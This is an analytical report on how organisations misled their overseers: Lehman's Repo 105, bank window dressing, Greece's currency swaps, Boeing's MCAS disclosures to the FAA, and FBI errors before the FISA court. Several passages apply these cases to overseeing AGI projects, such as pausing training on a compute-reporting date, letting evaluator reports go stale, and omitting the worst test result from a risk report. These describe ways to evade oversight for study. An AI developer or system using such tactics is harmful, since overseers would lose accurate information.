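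Repo 105 made little sense as a way to raise money, because it cost more than an ordinary repo, which Lehman could have done with the same securities and largely the same lenders. Valukas found many internal documents about using it to shrink the balance sheet, but few if any that gave another purpose. In April 2008, Bart McDade, who became Lehman's president that June, called it "another drug we r on" in an email.

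Lehman had internal limits on its use of Repo 105. One capped the total, at about $25 billion in 2007, and another was supposed to keep month-end use below 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said these rules were meant to ensure a legitimate business purpose. Valukas thought their only purpose was to keep a quarter-end spike from attracting notice. Lehman ignored the limits, and by February 2008 the total was about twice the cap.

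Martin Kelly, a later financial controller, warned two successive chief financial officers, Erin Callan and Ian Lowitt, that the deals had no economic substance and would put Lehman's reputation at risk if the public found out. He also told Valukas that even a careful reader of Lehman's filings would not have discovered the deals.

In March 2008 Callan told analysts that Lehman was trying to offer "a great amount of transparency on the balance sheet" and was reducing leverage by selling less liquid assets. The statement about sales may well have been true, but she did not mention Repo 105. The notes to Lehman's accounts were worse, because they described its repos as financings, which was false for the tens of billions of dollars' worth that it had booked as sales.

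Valukas never decided whether Repo 105 complied with the accounting standard. He did not need to, because US securities rules separately require managers to discuss known commitments and off-balance-sheet arrangements that could materially affect the company. Lehman's promise to pay back $50 billion within days was such a commitment, however Lehman had booked it. He found "colorable claims" (claims with enough evidence to put before a court) that Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three chief financial officers had breached their duties and that Ernst & Young had been negligent. This was not a finding that any of them was liable.

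Fuld said he did not remember Repo 105, but McDade recalled going through the quarter-end totals with him in June 2008. Fuld told Congress that the report "distorted the relevant facts" and that the accounting followed standard practice (InvestmentNews, *Fuld*). He may have been right about the accounting, but that does not address the complaint about disclosure.

### Supervisors inside the bank

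After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed teams inside Lehman. These teams were embedded observers, meaning representatives of an overseer who work inside the organisation it oversees. They were there in May when Lehman moved $50.4 billion off its balance sheet, but they did not know about it.

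Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that he had found no evidence that Lehman withheld information any agency had requested. But he saw no sign that the SEC had asked basic questions about off-balance-sheet deals. He thought these questions were obvious after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts through such deals.

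From April 2008, Lehman's senior executives received a daily report with a column headed "Repo 105". The supervisors also received daily reports, but theirs covered liquidity, the cash that Lehman could raise at short notice, because a shortage of cash had nearly bankrupted Bear Stearns. Matthew Eichner, who worked on the SEC's supervision of Lehman, said that his group put little weight on leverage figures for such complicated firms. He said they would not have concluded from the volume of Repo 105 "that something was terribly wrong". That view is defensible for a supervisor, but investors and rating agencies did rely on leverage, and the SEC was supposed to protect investors. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, said that the practice would have been "a huge issue" at a bank under its supervision.

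The teams did not do much better on liquidity. In June 2008 Lehman placed $2 billion with Citibank, which in practice it could not withdraw without disrupting its business, and pledged $5 billion to JPMorgan. It kept counting nearly all of this in its reported liquidity pool of about $40 billion. The SEC knew about the Citibank deposit that month and thought it should not count, but it neither made Lehman remove the deposit nor asked whether there were others like it. The New York Fed knew about the JPMorgan pledge by July, and by 20 August it had realised that Lehman was counting it. Neither agency told the other. On 10 September Lehman announced a pool of about $41 billion, but two days later it had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash.

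The SEC also knew that Lehman's stress tests left out commercial property, one of its riskiest holdings. The tests that Lehman shared with the SEC showed losses of less than $4 billion in every scenario. When Lehman included the missing assets in trial tests, the losses were $9.4 billion in one case and $13.4 billion in another. The results shared with the SEC were accurate but gave false comfort because the tests were badly chosen. The SEC could have challenged that choice without knowing the results of the trial tests.

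No agency considered itself fully in charge of Lehman, and this was part of the trouble. In *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*, Bernanke (2010) told Congress that the Federal Reserve, which he chaired, was not Lehman's supervisor. The SEC's former chairman told Valukas that the agency's legal powers covered only Lehman's broker-dealer subsidiary. But Valukas thought the SEC had broad authority over the whole firm, which it had used mainly to collect data. An observer inside an AI developer, like a supervisor at a bank, would need to see the reports that the developer's executives read and have the backing of an agency willing to act.

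### Banks that shrink for a day

Munyan (2015) recounts in a doctoral dissertation that the SEC later looked into other US financial institutions and concluded that Lehman was an isolated case. But a bank can also lower its leverage for the reporting date without creative accounting, by doing less business that day. Bankers call this window dressing. The figure the bank reports is true, but only for a few days.

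Researchers could measure the practice because national rules differed. After the 2008 crisis, the Basel III international standards introduced a minimum leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures, so a higher ratio is safer. Banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported the ratio as of the last day of the quarter. American and, from 2017, British banks reported mostly daily averages. All of these banks borrow in the US repo market, so researchers could compare their behaviour on the same days.

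The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, found the expected difference in its *Annual Economic Report 2018* (2018). The year-end drop in major euro-area banks' dollar repo borrowing grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after banks began disclosing the ratio in 2015. Swiss banks showed a similar pattern, but it was weaker among British and American banks. The contrast is even sharper in the market where dealers lend to one another. Liberty Street Economics' *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), by New York Fed staff, reports that European banks lent a net $33 billion in that market on an ordinary day and less than $0.25 billion at quarter-end. Japanese banks were an exception, since they also reported a single day's figure but barely changed their borrowing in the main market that the staff studied.

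Banks were already cutting their repo borrowing at quarter-ends before Basel III. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) used confidential daily data from 2008 to 2014 and found that non-US banks cut their borrowing in one large part of the US repo market by an average of $170 billion before each quarter-end, about a tenth of the total. To test whether lenders were causing the drop, he compared different dealers borrowing from the same lender, and he concluded that the dealers were responsible. Unlike Lehman, these banks appeared to sell the assets outright, and he found no obligation to buy them back.

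Banks from different countries differ in many ways besides their reporting rules, so a change of rule within one country is better evidence. In January 2017 the UK switched its largest banks from averaging monthly figures to averaging daily ones. The change affected four of the 16 dealers in repos backed by British government bonds. *Repo Market Functioning* (Kotidis and van Horen, 2018) compared how the two groups treated the same clients. Affected dealers accepted 27% less repo on average after the change, while the others accepted 14% more. Once every day counted, the affected banks evidently found their usual volume of repo too expensive. A drawback of the stricter rule was that they withdrew mostly from small clients, though foreign dealers made up part of the loss.

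Reporting daily averages would have made Repo 105 much less useful. If Lehman had kept the full $50.4 billion off its books for only ten of the 92 days in the quarter to May 2008, its average assets would have been about $5.5 billion lower, which would have reduced net leverage by 0.2 instead of about 1.85. Similarly, an AGI project that had to report how much computing power it was using on a fixed date could pause a training run for that day.

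In 2018 BIS suggested aligning national rules on averages, supervising more actively, or making banks publish both average and quarter-end figures. That October the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, called window dressing a concern, according to The DESK's *BIS targets liquidity cliff in repo*. In 2019 the committee required large international banks to disclose the ratio calculated with daily averages for repos and similar deals, as well as the quarter-end ratio.

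The committee later also proposed averaging for the scores that determine how much extra capital the most important banks must hold. It estimated that window dressing explained about half of the year-end contractions it observed, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence was not robust. They had a point about reading too much into the totals, since the other half of the contractions presumably had ordinary causes. But *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* (Bassi, Behn and colleagues, 2024) used individual transactions in euro repo markets to establish a causal link between such contractions and banks' reporting incentives.

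### Greece's currency swaps

Governments in the euro area must report their deficits and debts to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Greece joined the euro in 2001 and that year made a currency deal with the investment bank Goldman Sachs that reduced its reported debt.

An ordinary currency swap is a sensible precaution for a state that owes dollars but collects taxes in euros. The bank takes over the dollar payments, and the state makes euro payments of equal value at the market exchange rate. Greece and Goldman Sachs used an invented rate instead, which is why such deals are called off-market swaps. In a simplified example, Greece might exchange dollars worth €100 million for €125 million. The extra €25 million is a loan, because Greece has to repay it through later payments under the contract. If Greece uses the money to pay off ordinary bonds, its recorded debt falls. European accounting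 rules at the time did not fully cover such contracts, so the later payments did not count as debt.

IBTimes UK puts the extra credit at about €1 billion, but Eurostat's eventual figure was higher. *Falsification of Greek public finance data*, The Market Oracle's commentary on Eurostat's findings, reports €2.83 billion of undisclosed debt in 2001, which rose to €5.125 billion by 2006 after the parties restructured the swap.

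In 2008 Eurostat asked euro-area governments about off-market swaps. Greece answered that it had none, and Eurostat later said it had been misled. In February 2010 the New York Times reported on the Goldman Sachs deal, and Eurostat requested details of every off-market currency swap since 2001. This time Greece admitted to the 2001 swap, but its information was still incomplete, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eurostat Wants More Access to EU Gov't Accounts*. In April an EU official said the swaps were "not in the numbers yet" (ForexLive, 2010). Eurostat settled how to record them only in September, after a series of visits to Athens, and Greece's official debt then went up.

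The episode also reflects poorly on Eurostat. *The Greek data crises* records that by January 2010 Eurostat staff had made ten visits to Greece and formally expressed reservations about its data five times. The trade magazine Risk had described the swap in 2003, and a Goldman Sachs official testified that Eurostat had been told about it. Eurostat maintained that it learned of the deal only in 2010, according to Central Banking's *Eurostat continues to deny knowledge of Greece-Goldman swaps*. If Eurostat is right, it missed a published article about a government whose data it repeatedly questioned.

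Defenders of the swaps say that the rules allowed them in 2001. The man who ran Greece's debt agency at the time also said they were too small to matter much. His argument is reasonable, since Greece's debt was about €300 billion at the end of 2009 and even €5.1 billion was less than 2% of that. A swap made in 2001 also can't have got Greece into the euro, because the EU had approved its entry in 2000. The official report of May 2000 put the 1999 deficit at 1.6% of national income, which later revisions raised to 5.8%. Greece disguised its finances far more by misreporting ordinary spending and revenue than by using the swaps.

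The accounting rules let Greece leave the swap out of its debt in 2001, but they did not entitle it to deny in 2008 that the swap existed. Although Greece answered falsely, Eurostat's question was useful. Until then Greece could say that it had only followed the rules, but to keep the swap hidden after that, it had to make a statement that Eurostat could later show to be untrue.

### New powers and fines

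In July 2010 the EU amended its regulation on deficit statistics to provide a basis for "methodological visits" (European Commission, 2011). These visits let Eurostat examine a government's underlying accounts when it doubts the reported totals. Eurostat now also asks every member state about off-market swaps twice a year, when it collects the deficit and debt figures.

Since 2011, Regulation 1173/2011 has allowed the Council, which represents the member governments, to fine a euro-area state up to 0.2% of its annual national income for misrepresenting its deficit or debt. The Council first used this power in 2015, fining Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its figures for years. The maximum fine for Spain was about €2 billion. In 2018 the Council fined Austria over debt that the state of Salzburg had misreported. The regulation covers serious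 negligence as well as intent, so the Council did not have to prove in either case that officials had meant to deceive anyone.

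## Boeing's account of the 737 MAX to the aviation regulator

Boeing told one group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, about an important change to the flight controls of its 737 MAX, but did not tell the group that decided how much training pilots needed. The first group did not pass this on to the second, much as Lehman's two supervisors did not tell each other everything they knew. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people.

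### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX was an update of the 737 Next Generation with larger, more efficient engines. Their size and position made the nose pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that airline pilots don't normally fly but that FAA standards cover. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

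In the original design, MCAS could act only in those turns, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). The plane was then found to handle unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS down to about Mach 0.2. The US Department of Justice (2021) notes in the statement of facts attached to its settlement with Boeing that MCAS could then act across nearly the plane's whole speed range, including the speeds around takeoff and landing.

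After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that MCAS lacked protections against a bad signal, such as comparing several sensors. Boeing instead assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought a crew could easily correct. If the crew took eight seconds, the stabiliser would have moved twice as far.

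The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind this assumption, and they cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. Boeing also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, since the crew would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. The reviewers concluded from preliminary information that Boeing's basic assumptions about how crews respond did not appear to hold in either accident.

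### Which part of the FAA knew

The FAA had to decide whether the MAX met airworthiness standards and what training pilots of the older 737 would need before flying it. Different groups, with different staff and reporting lines, made these two decisions. Boeing used separate teams to supply each group with information.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots would need for the MAX, on a scale from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. Pilots could complete Level B in a few hours on a tablet, whereas Level D generally required a full flight simulator. Boeing wanted a requirement no higher than Level B, because cheap training gave airlines that already flew the 737 a reason to stay with it. In December 2014, one of the Boeing pilots who dealt with the group joked in an email that he would be blamed for losing Level B and costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

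In June 2015 Boeing told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, which was how Boeing had originally designed it. Boeing later told the FAA's airworthiness staff that it had widened the conditions for activating MCAS, but the Evaluation Group did not hear of this. In August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B on the assumption that Boeing would make no significant changes to the plane's systems, although the change to MCAS was already such a change.

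The chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, led the Boeing team responsible for informing the Evaluation Group. Boeing accepted in the settlement that he discovered the change in a simulator on 15 November 2016, though the settlement does not name him. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the change.

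The reply was a fair defence of what they had said up to that day. But according to the agreed account, neither man corrected the group's understanding afterwards. A week later Boeing returned the group's draft report on the MAX and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS: "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." The group had agreed to this, but the reason was no longer true. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the group to delete the reference and gave the same reason.

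The Evaluation Group's July 2017 report specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The report determined what manufacturers had to include in manuals and training materials for US airlines, so those left out MCAS too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that someone had decided during certification to remove MCAS from the draft crew operating manual. As a result, the board that assessed training was not fully aware of the system and could not judge what pilots needed to know.

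After the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave the Evaluation Group a presentation saying that the two had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. This was true, but the US Department of Justice called it misleading because the presentation left out the 2016 messages and the fact that the group had agreed without knowing that MCAS had changed. The presentation is a clearer example of misleading with true statements than the earlier emails.

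A later event made the 2015 briefing misleading, which none of the earlier cases quite illustrates. An AGI project could mislead its overseers in the same way without any effort. If outside evaluators test a model and the project then trains it further or connects it to new tools, the test report is still accurate about the version they tested but no longer describes the current one. Somebody has to be responsible for reporting the change to the evaluators as well as to the office that approved it.

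### One system in many documents

The settlement states that Boeing disclosed the wider range to the airworthiness staff, but even they may not have understood MCAS well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that some FAA staff may have had briefings, but it could not see what those covered. It saw the formal certification documents and concluded that they would not have made the FAA's engineers aware of key details such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser.

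Many of the documents were revisions of older ones for the 737 Next Generation, and the description of MCAS was spread across several documents. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's analysis of what could go wrong, and important assumptions appeared only in internal papers. The reviewers wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that information had reached "disconnected groups" in such small pieces that it was hard to recognise what the system could do.

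Some of the documents were also out of date. Boeing based its safety assessment on Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only the high-speed settings. It added the low-speed settings in Revision D and certified the plane with Revision E, but did not update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. An assessor who read the document would have found an analysis of the original MCAS design.

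Part of the safety arithmetic shows why an old analysis can matter. For a failure that it classed as hazardous, Boeing needed a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

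The reviewers objected that Boeing had taken the second figure from guidance meant for choosing test flights. The multiplication is valid only if the plane is in the dangerous conditions as rarely as that figure implies, which is more plausible for a system that works only in extreme turns than for one that also works at ordinary speeds.

Boeing's classification of MCAS also reduced scrutiny, because FAA rules for updated aircraft focus on what has changed. Boeing treated MCAS as a function of the speed trim system, which the older 737 already had. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 used a version of it. The reviewers thought that MCAS differed enough from the tanker's version to count as novel and that Boeing should have pointed it out clearly. If the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded an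 issue paper, a document in which the agency and the manufacturer settle how to handle an unusual design. The reviewers believed that such a paper would probably have identified the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface pilots use to raise the nose.

The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under a long-standing American arrangement, Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. The Boeing organisation that did this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing's procedures required employees who acted for the FAA to try to settle problems internally before going to the agency's experts. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement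 would probably have led to a safer design, though they did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world.

The Democratic majority staff of a House committee judged Boeing more harshly than the technical reviewers, who only raised the possibility that poor communication was partly responsible. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) reports the staff's conclusion that the crashes resulted from faulty assumptions by engineers, insufficient openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient" supervision by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the report's five main themes. Boeing's own admissions support the charge that it concealed information from the Evaluation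 Group, but they don't establish that it hid MCAS from the airworthiness staff. Delegation, thin staffing and scattered paperwork could explain much of what the airworthiness staff didn't know.

When a company splits information between overseers, what each one receives may look complete. The FAA's training group had a description of MCAS and no reason to think there was another. Someone would have had to compare what Boeing had told the two groups to find the difference, and nobody at the FAA had that job.

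### The pilot's acquittal and the end of Boeing's case

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution. The company admitted responsibility for its employees' conduct and accepted that their misleading statements, half-truths and omissions had led the Evaluation Group to delete MCAS from its report. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which just under a tenth was a criminal penalty. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), the penalty was $243.6 million, and the rest was $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines.

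Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. The settlement prohibited Boeing from contradicting the agreed facts but let employees dispute them in their own trials, so the jury was free to reject an account that Boeing had accepted. Jurors do not give reasons, so the acquittal shows only that prosecutors failed to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the Evaluation Group had the information it needed. Nobody disputes that the group learned of the wider range only after the first crash.

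Individual blame is hard to prove when disclosure is split among several people. Engineers widened the range of MCAS, but the Evaluation Group was briefed by pilots who had not made the change. Each could believe, or plausibly claim to believe, that someone else had told the FAA. A prosecutor must show what one person knew and intended at a particular moment, although the organisation as a whole had every relevant fact. Overseers who rely on the threat of prosecuting individuals may therefore have little influence over a large AI developer whose safety, security and government-relations teams each speak to a different agency. A duty on the organisation to give each overseer the facts it needs avoids this difficulty, but it also makes it easier for everyone inside to escape blame.

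The case against Boeing itself lasted much longer. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that the department declared Boeing in breach of the settlement in May 2024 for failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The two sides then negotiated a guilty plea, which the court rejected that December. In May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

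The department argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape any further punishment, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. Forkner's acquittal presumably made that risk look real. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, even though he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He believed he had no authority to refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors, according to FlightGlobal. Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused a rehearing in May 2026, and the criminal case over the 737 MAX ended without any convictions.

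### The disclosure duty of 2020

Congress had meanwhile changed what manufacturers must disclose. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires anyone who applies for or holds a design approval for a large airliner to give the FAA "safety critical information". This includes:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it controls the plane in flight without a command from the crew
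- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
- any bad handling quality that meets the rules only with the help of software
- safety assessments of the systems concerned

MCAS would have fallen under the first and fourth items. The Act defines the information by what a system does, so it would not have mattered whether Boeing called MCAS new or part of speed trim. The duty also applies when the FAA has delegated its checks to the manufacturer's employees.

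The FAA sets the form and timing of the first submission. After that, the manufacturer must report any new information, design change or change of analysis that would materially alter what it has submitted. The FAA must also set several points during certification at which it reconsiders whether changes have made a system novel. These provisions address the problem of a description that was true in 2015 and wrong by 2016. They address split disclosure less clearly, because the manufacturer owes the duty to the FAA as a whole, and Boeing had told part of the FAA. A separate rule requires manuals to describe any system that acts without the crew's command and to explain what to do if it fails. If that rule had applied to the MAX, deleting MCAS from the manual would have been a breach regardless of what the Evaluation Group had agreed to.

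A manufacturer that knowingly violates the duty faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is far less than the tens of millions of dollars a Boeing pilot thought losing Level B would cost, so the FAA's power to withhold approval is probably the stronger incentive.

Little public evidence shows how well the duty works, partly because manufacturers send the information to the FAA and do not publish it. The Justice Department's 2024 finding of breach is discouraging, although it did not concern this law. Prosecutors judged that Boeing had not done enough to strengthen its controls against deceiving regulators, more than three years after promising to do so. The new duty depends on much the same controls to get information about a design change from the engineers to the FAA.

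## The FBI's wiretap applications to a secret court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, decides whether the government may secretly wiretap or search people suspected of spying or terrorism. The court knows little about these people beyond what the government writes in its application. The FAA could in principle have flown the 737 MAX itself to see what MCAS did, but the court has no comparable way to check what the government tells it.

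The FISA court sits in secret and the target doesn't know about the case, so nobody argues the other side. Judges also approve ordinary criminal wiretaps after hearing only the government, but a defendant may be able to challenge one later. Targets of FISA surveillance generally have not had that chance. Officials cleared to oversee a classified AGI project would probably be in a similar position to the court. They would hear from the project and almost nobody else, because rival companies, independent researchers and journalists would not know what to dispute.

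In ordinary litigation, a lawyer may not lie to the judge but can usually leave it to the other side to point out weaknesses in the case. When a lawyer appears before a judge with no other side present, American rules of professional conduct require the lawyer to disclose all the material facts, favourable or not. This heightened duty of candour is a completeness duty, a legal obligation to disclose everything relevant as well as to avoid false statements. The surveillance court's own rules also required disclosure of all material facts. Under FBI policy, a fact was material if it was relevant to probable cause, which here means good reason to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power.

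The court had complained about the government's candour before. In October 2011 Judge John Bates found that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year through a programme the court had approved based on a narrower description. The court learned of this because the government eventually reported it. Bates counted it as the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme.

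### The applications to wiretap Carter Page

In 2016 the FBI was investigating whether anyone in Donald Trump's presidential campaign was coordinating with Russia. It applied to wiretap Carter Page, who had advised the campaign on foreign policy. The court approved the first application on 21 October 2016 and three renewals in 2017, which allowed about 11 months of surveillance. A different judge considered each application.

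The Department of Justice (DOJ) files the FBI's applications, and its inspector general investigates both organisations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors and omissions. Seven were in the first application, and the FBI repeated them in each renewal. The renewals together added ten more.

Part of the case against Page rested on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's links with Russia. Steele had no first-hand knowledge of what he reported and relied on a main source, who gathered information from other people. The FBI interviewed this source in January 2017. In the last two renewals, it told the court that it had done so in an "effort to further corroborate Steele's reporting" and had found the source "truthful and cooperative".

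The FBI did find the source credible, so the statement was probably true. But the FBI did not tell the court that the source had contradicted Steele. Steele had reported a "well-developed conspiracy" between the campaign and Russia and attributed the claim to one of the source's contacts, but what the source said they had heard from that contact did not support it. Steele had also reported in July 2016 that Page had secretly met the head of the Russian energy company Rosneft. The source denied having told him so that month. A judge would naturally assume that a truthful source, interviewed to corroborate the reports, had done so, when the source's truthfulness was actually a reason to doubt Steele.

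DOJ officials made the same mistake in July 2018. Before they knew about the contradictions, they sent the court a letter that defended the applications and cited the interview as further corroboration.

The FBI also relied on Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The contacts were real, but Page had told another US agency about some of them, which made him look much less like a Russian agent. That agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and one of its employees thought he had "candidly described" his dealings with one of the officers.

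A DOJ lawyer drafting the first application asked the FBI agent on the case whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. The agent gave a false answer, saying that the relationship was "dated", from Page's time in Moscow between 2004 and 2007, and "outside scope". The other agency had given the FBI the correct dates the month before. The lawyer's question was direct, like Eurostat's question to Greece about its swaps, so the agent could not mislead merely by staying silent.

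The FBI also quoted Page selectively. In October 2016 an informant secretly recorded him talking about an "open checkbook" from certain Russians to fund a think tank, and the FBI included this in the application. It left out other things he told the informant that month, including that he had not met the head of Rosneft or a second Russian whom Steele had named. The court already knew of Page's denials in the press and in a letter to the FBI's director, but the private denials should have counted for more, because even a guilty man has less reason to lie when he doesn't know that he is being recorded.

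In another case, a description went out of date, much as Boeing's description of MCAS did. A footnote in the first application said that the FBI "speculates" that the person who hired Steele wanted material to discredit Trump's campaign. The FBI did not update this description after it learned that Steele's reports were going to Hillary Clinton's campaign, among others, and that someone associated with the Democratic Party had hired the research firm.

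Some of the 17 errors and omissions were inaccurate statements. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", but the agent who had handled Steele said that most of it was uncorroborated and that prosecutors had never used any of it in one.

The first application went through more layers of review than usual, and the deputy attorney general approved it. One senior DOJ lawyer kept asking about Steele's possible political bias, which is why the application included the footnote. But the reviewers read the same selection of facts as the judge, so while they could question the FBI's reasoning, they had little chance of noticing omitted facts.

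The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found the omissions because it could compare the applications with the FBI's own records. It examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. It found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents had misled anyone on purpose, or that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the wiretap, but it did not find the agents' explanations satisfactory. Most said that they did not know or remember why they had left something out, that it might have been an oversight, or that they had not thought it relevant or important. The last explanation is the most troubling for an overseer, because the agents may have been deciding for themselves how much weight the court would give to a fact.

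An investigator can make similar mistakes. The emptywheel blog post *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019) accepted that the applications contained significant errors but argued that the inspector general had made errors of the same kind. The inspector general corrected several passages within two weeks of publishing the report. In one, he had written that Steele's main source "had no discussion" of WikiLeaks with a contact, when the source had said only that he or she did not recall any. The original wording made the contradiction with Steele look stronger than it was.

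### The altered email

One of the 17 involved falsification. In spring 2017 Page told reporters that he had helped US agencies in the past. The FBI supervisor who had to swear to the final renewal wanted a definite answer about this before signing. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, asked the other agency. Its liaison officer replied that Page had or used to have a relationship with the agency, and referred Clinesmith to the documents it had sent in August 2016.

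Clinesmith forwarded the genuine reply to the DOJ lawyer on the case, who answered that there was "no need to carry it any further". Clinesmith then inserted the words "not a source" into the email and sent the altered version to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement and received probation. No one else was convicted over the 17 errors. Forgery is easier to prove than a deliberate omission, because investigators can compare the original email with the altered one.

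The genuine email should have been enough to stop the application. It pointed to the documents that showed Page's real status, but the DOJ lawyer did not follow it up.

### What the accuracy check could not find

The FBI had introduced the Woods Procedures in 2001 to keep its applications accurate, after the court raised concerns in November 2000 about errors in 75 of them. The agent on the case compiles a file with a document to support every factual statement in the application. A supervisor then confirms that the documents match the statements, and the agent and supervisor both sign a form. For a renewal, the agent has to recheck the old statements as well as check the new ones.

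The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) notes that the procedures do not address completeness. The check looks for a document that supports each sentence in the application, so it does not catch facts the agent left out. The statement that Steele's source was "truthful and cooperative" would pass if the file held a record of the interview that supported it, even if the same record showed the source contradicting Steele.

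Financial auditors deal with the same problem by checking in both directions. To test whether the sales in a company's books are real, they pick entries from the books and look for the invoices. To test whether any debts are missing, they start with outside evidence such as suppliers' bills and look for the entries. The FBI's procedure included only the first kind of check. The second would require someone to read the whole case file and decide whether the court ought to know about each document. This takes much longer and requires judgement, as well as access to material that the agent did not cite. An AGI project could pass a check like the FBI's with a risk report that cites an internal document for every claim but omits the project's worst test result.

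The procedure was also weak because it did not require a second source to show that an informant's claims were true. The agent had to verify only that the application reported the claims accurately. The FBI never corroborated Steele's specific allegations about Page, but an accurate summary of them satisfied the rule.

The design was only partly to blame. The procedure required the agents to clear their description of Steele's record with his handling agent, and they did not. He later said he would not have approved it, so a proper check would have caught that error.

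### The audit of 29 other applications

The Page case was politically contentious, so it might have been unusual. To find out, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 of the 3,399 applications concerning US citizens and residents that the FBI had filed from 2015 to 2019. The auditors chose the 29 by judgement instead of at random, so the results can't be used to estimate the error rate for the rest.

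The FBI could not find the original supporting file for four of the 29, and in three of those cases did not know whether one had ever existed. The auditors found problems in all 25 of the others, with an average of about 20 per application. After its own review, the DOJ reported 209 errors to the court:

| Type of error | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Judged material | 4 |
| Differed from the source document | 93 |
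| Wrong date | 42 |
| Typing error | 38 |
| No supporting document found | 17 |
| Attributed to the wrong source of information | 15 |

By coincidence, there were also 209 further statements for which the file lacked adequate support but the FBI later found it elsewhere.

The DOJ concluded that none of the errors, including the four material ones, had affected the court's findings of probable cause. Commentary in Lawfare described most of the errors as technical, which is fair for many of them. Of about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications, 64 were wrong or unsupported, or about one in 40. The DOJ judged only one of those 64 errors material. But some of the errors it called immaterial were substantial. In one application, the FBI wrote that the target had returned from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the file showed that the trip had been to a different continent.

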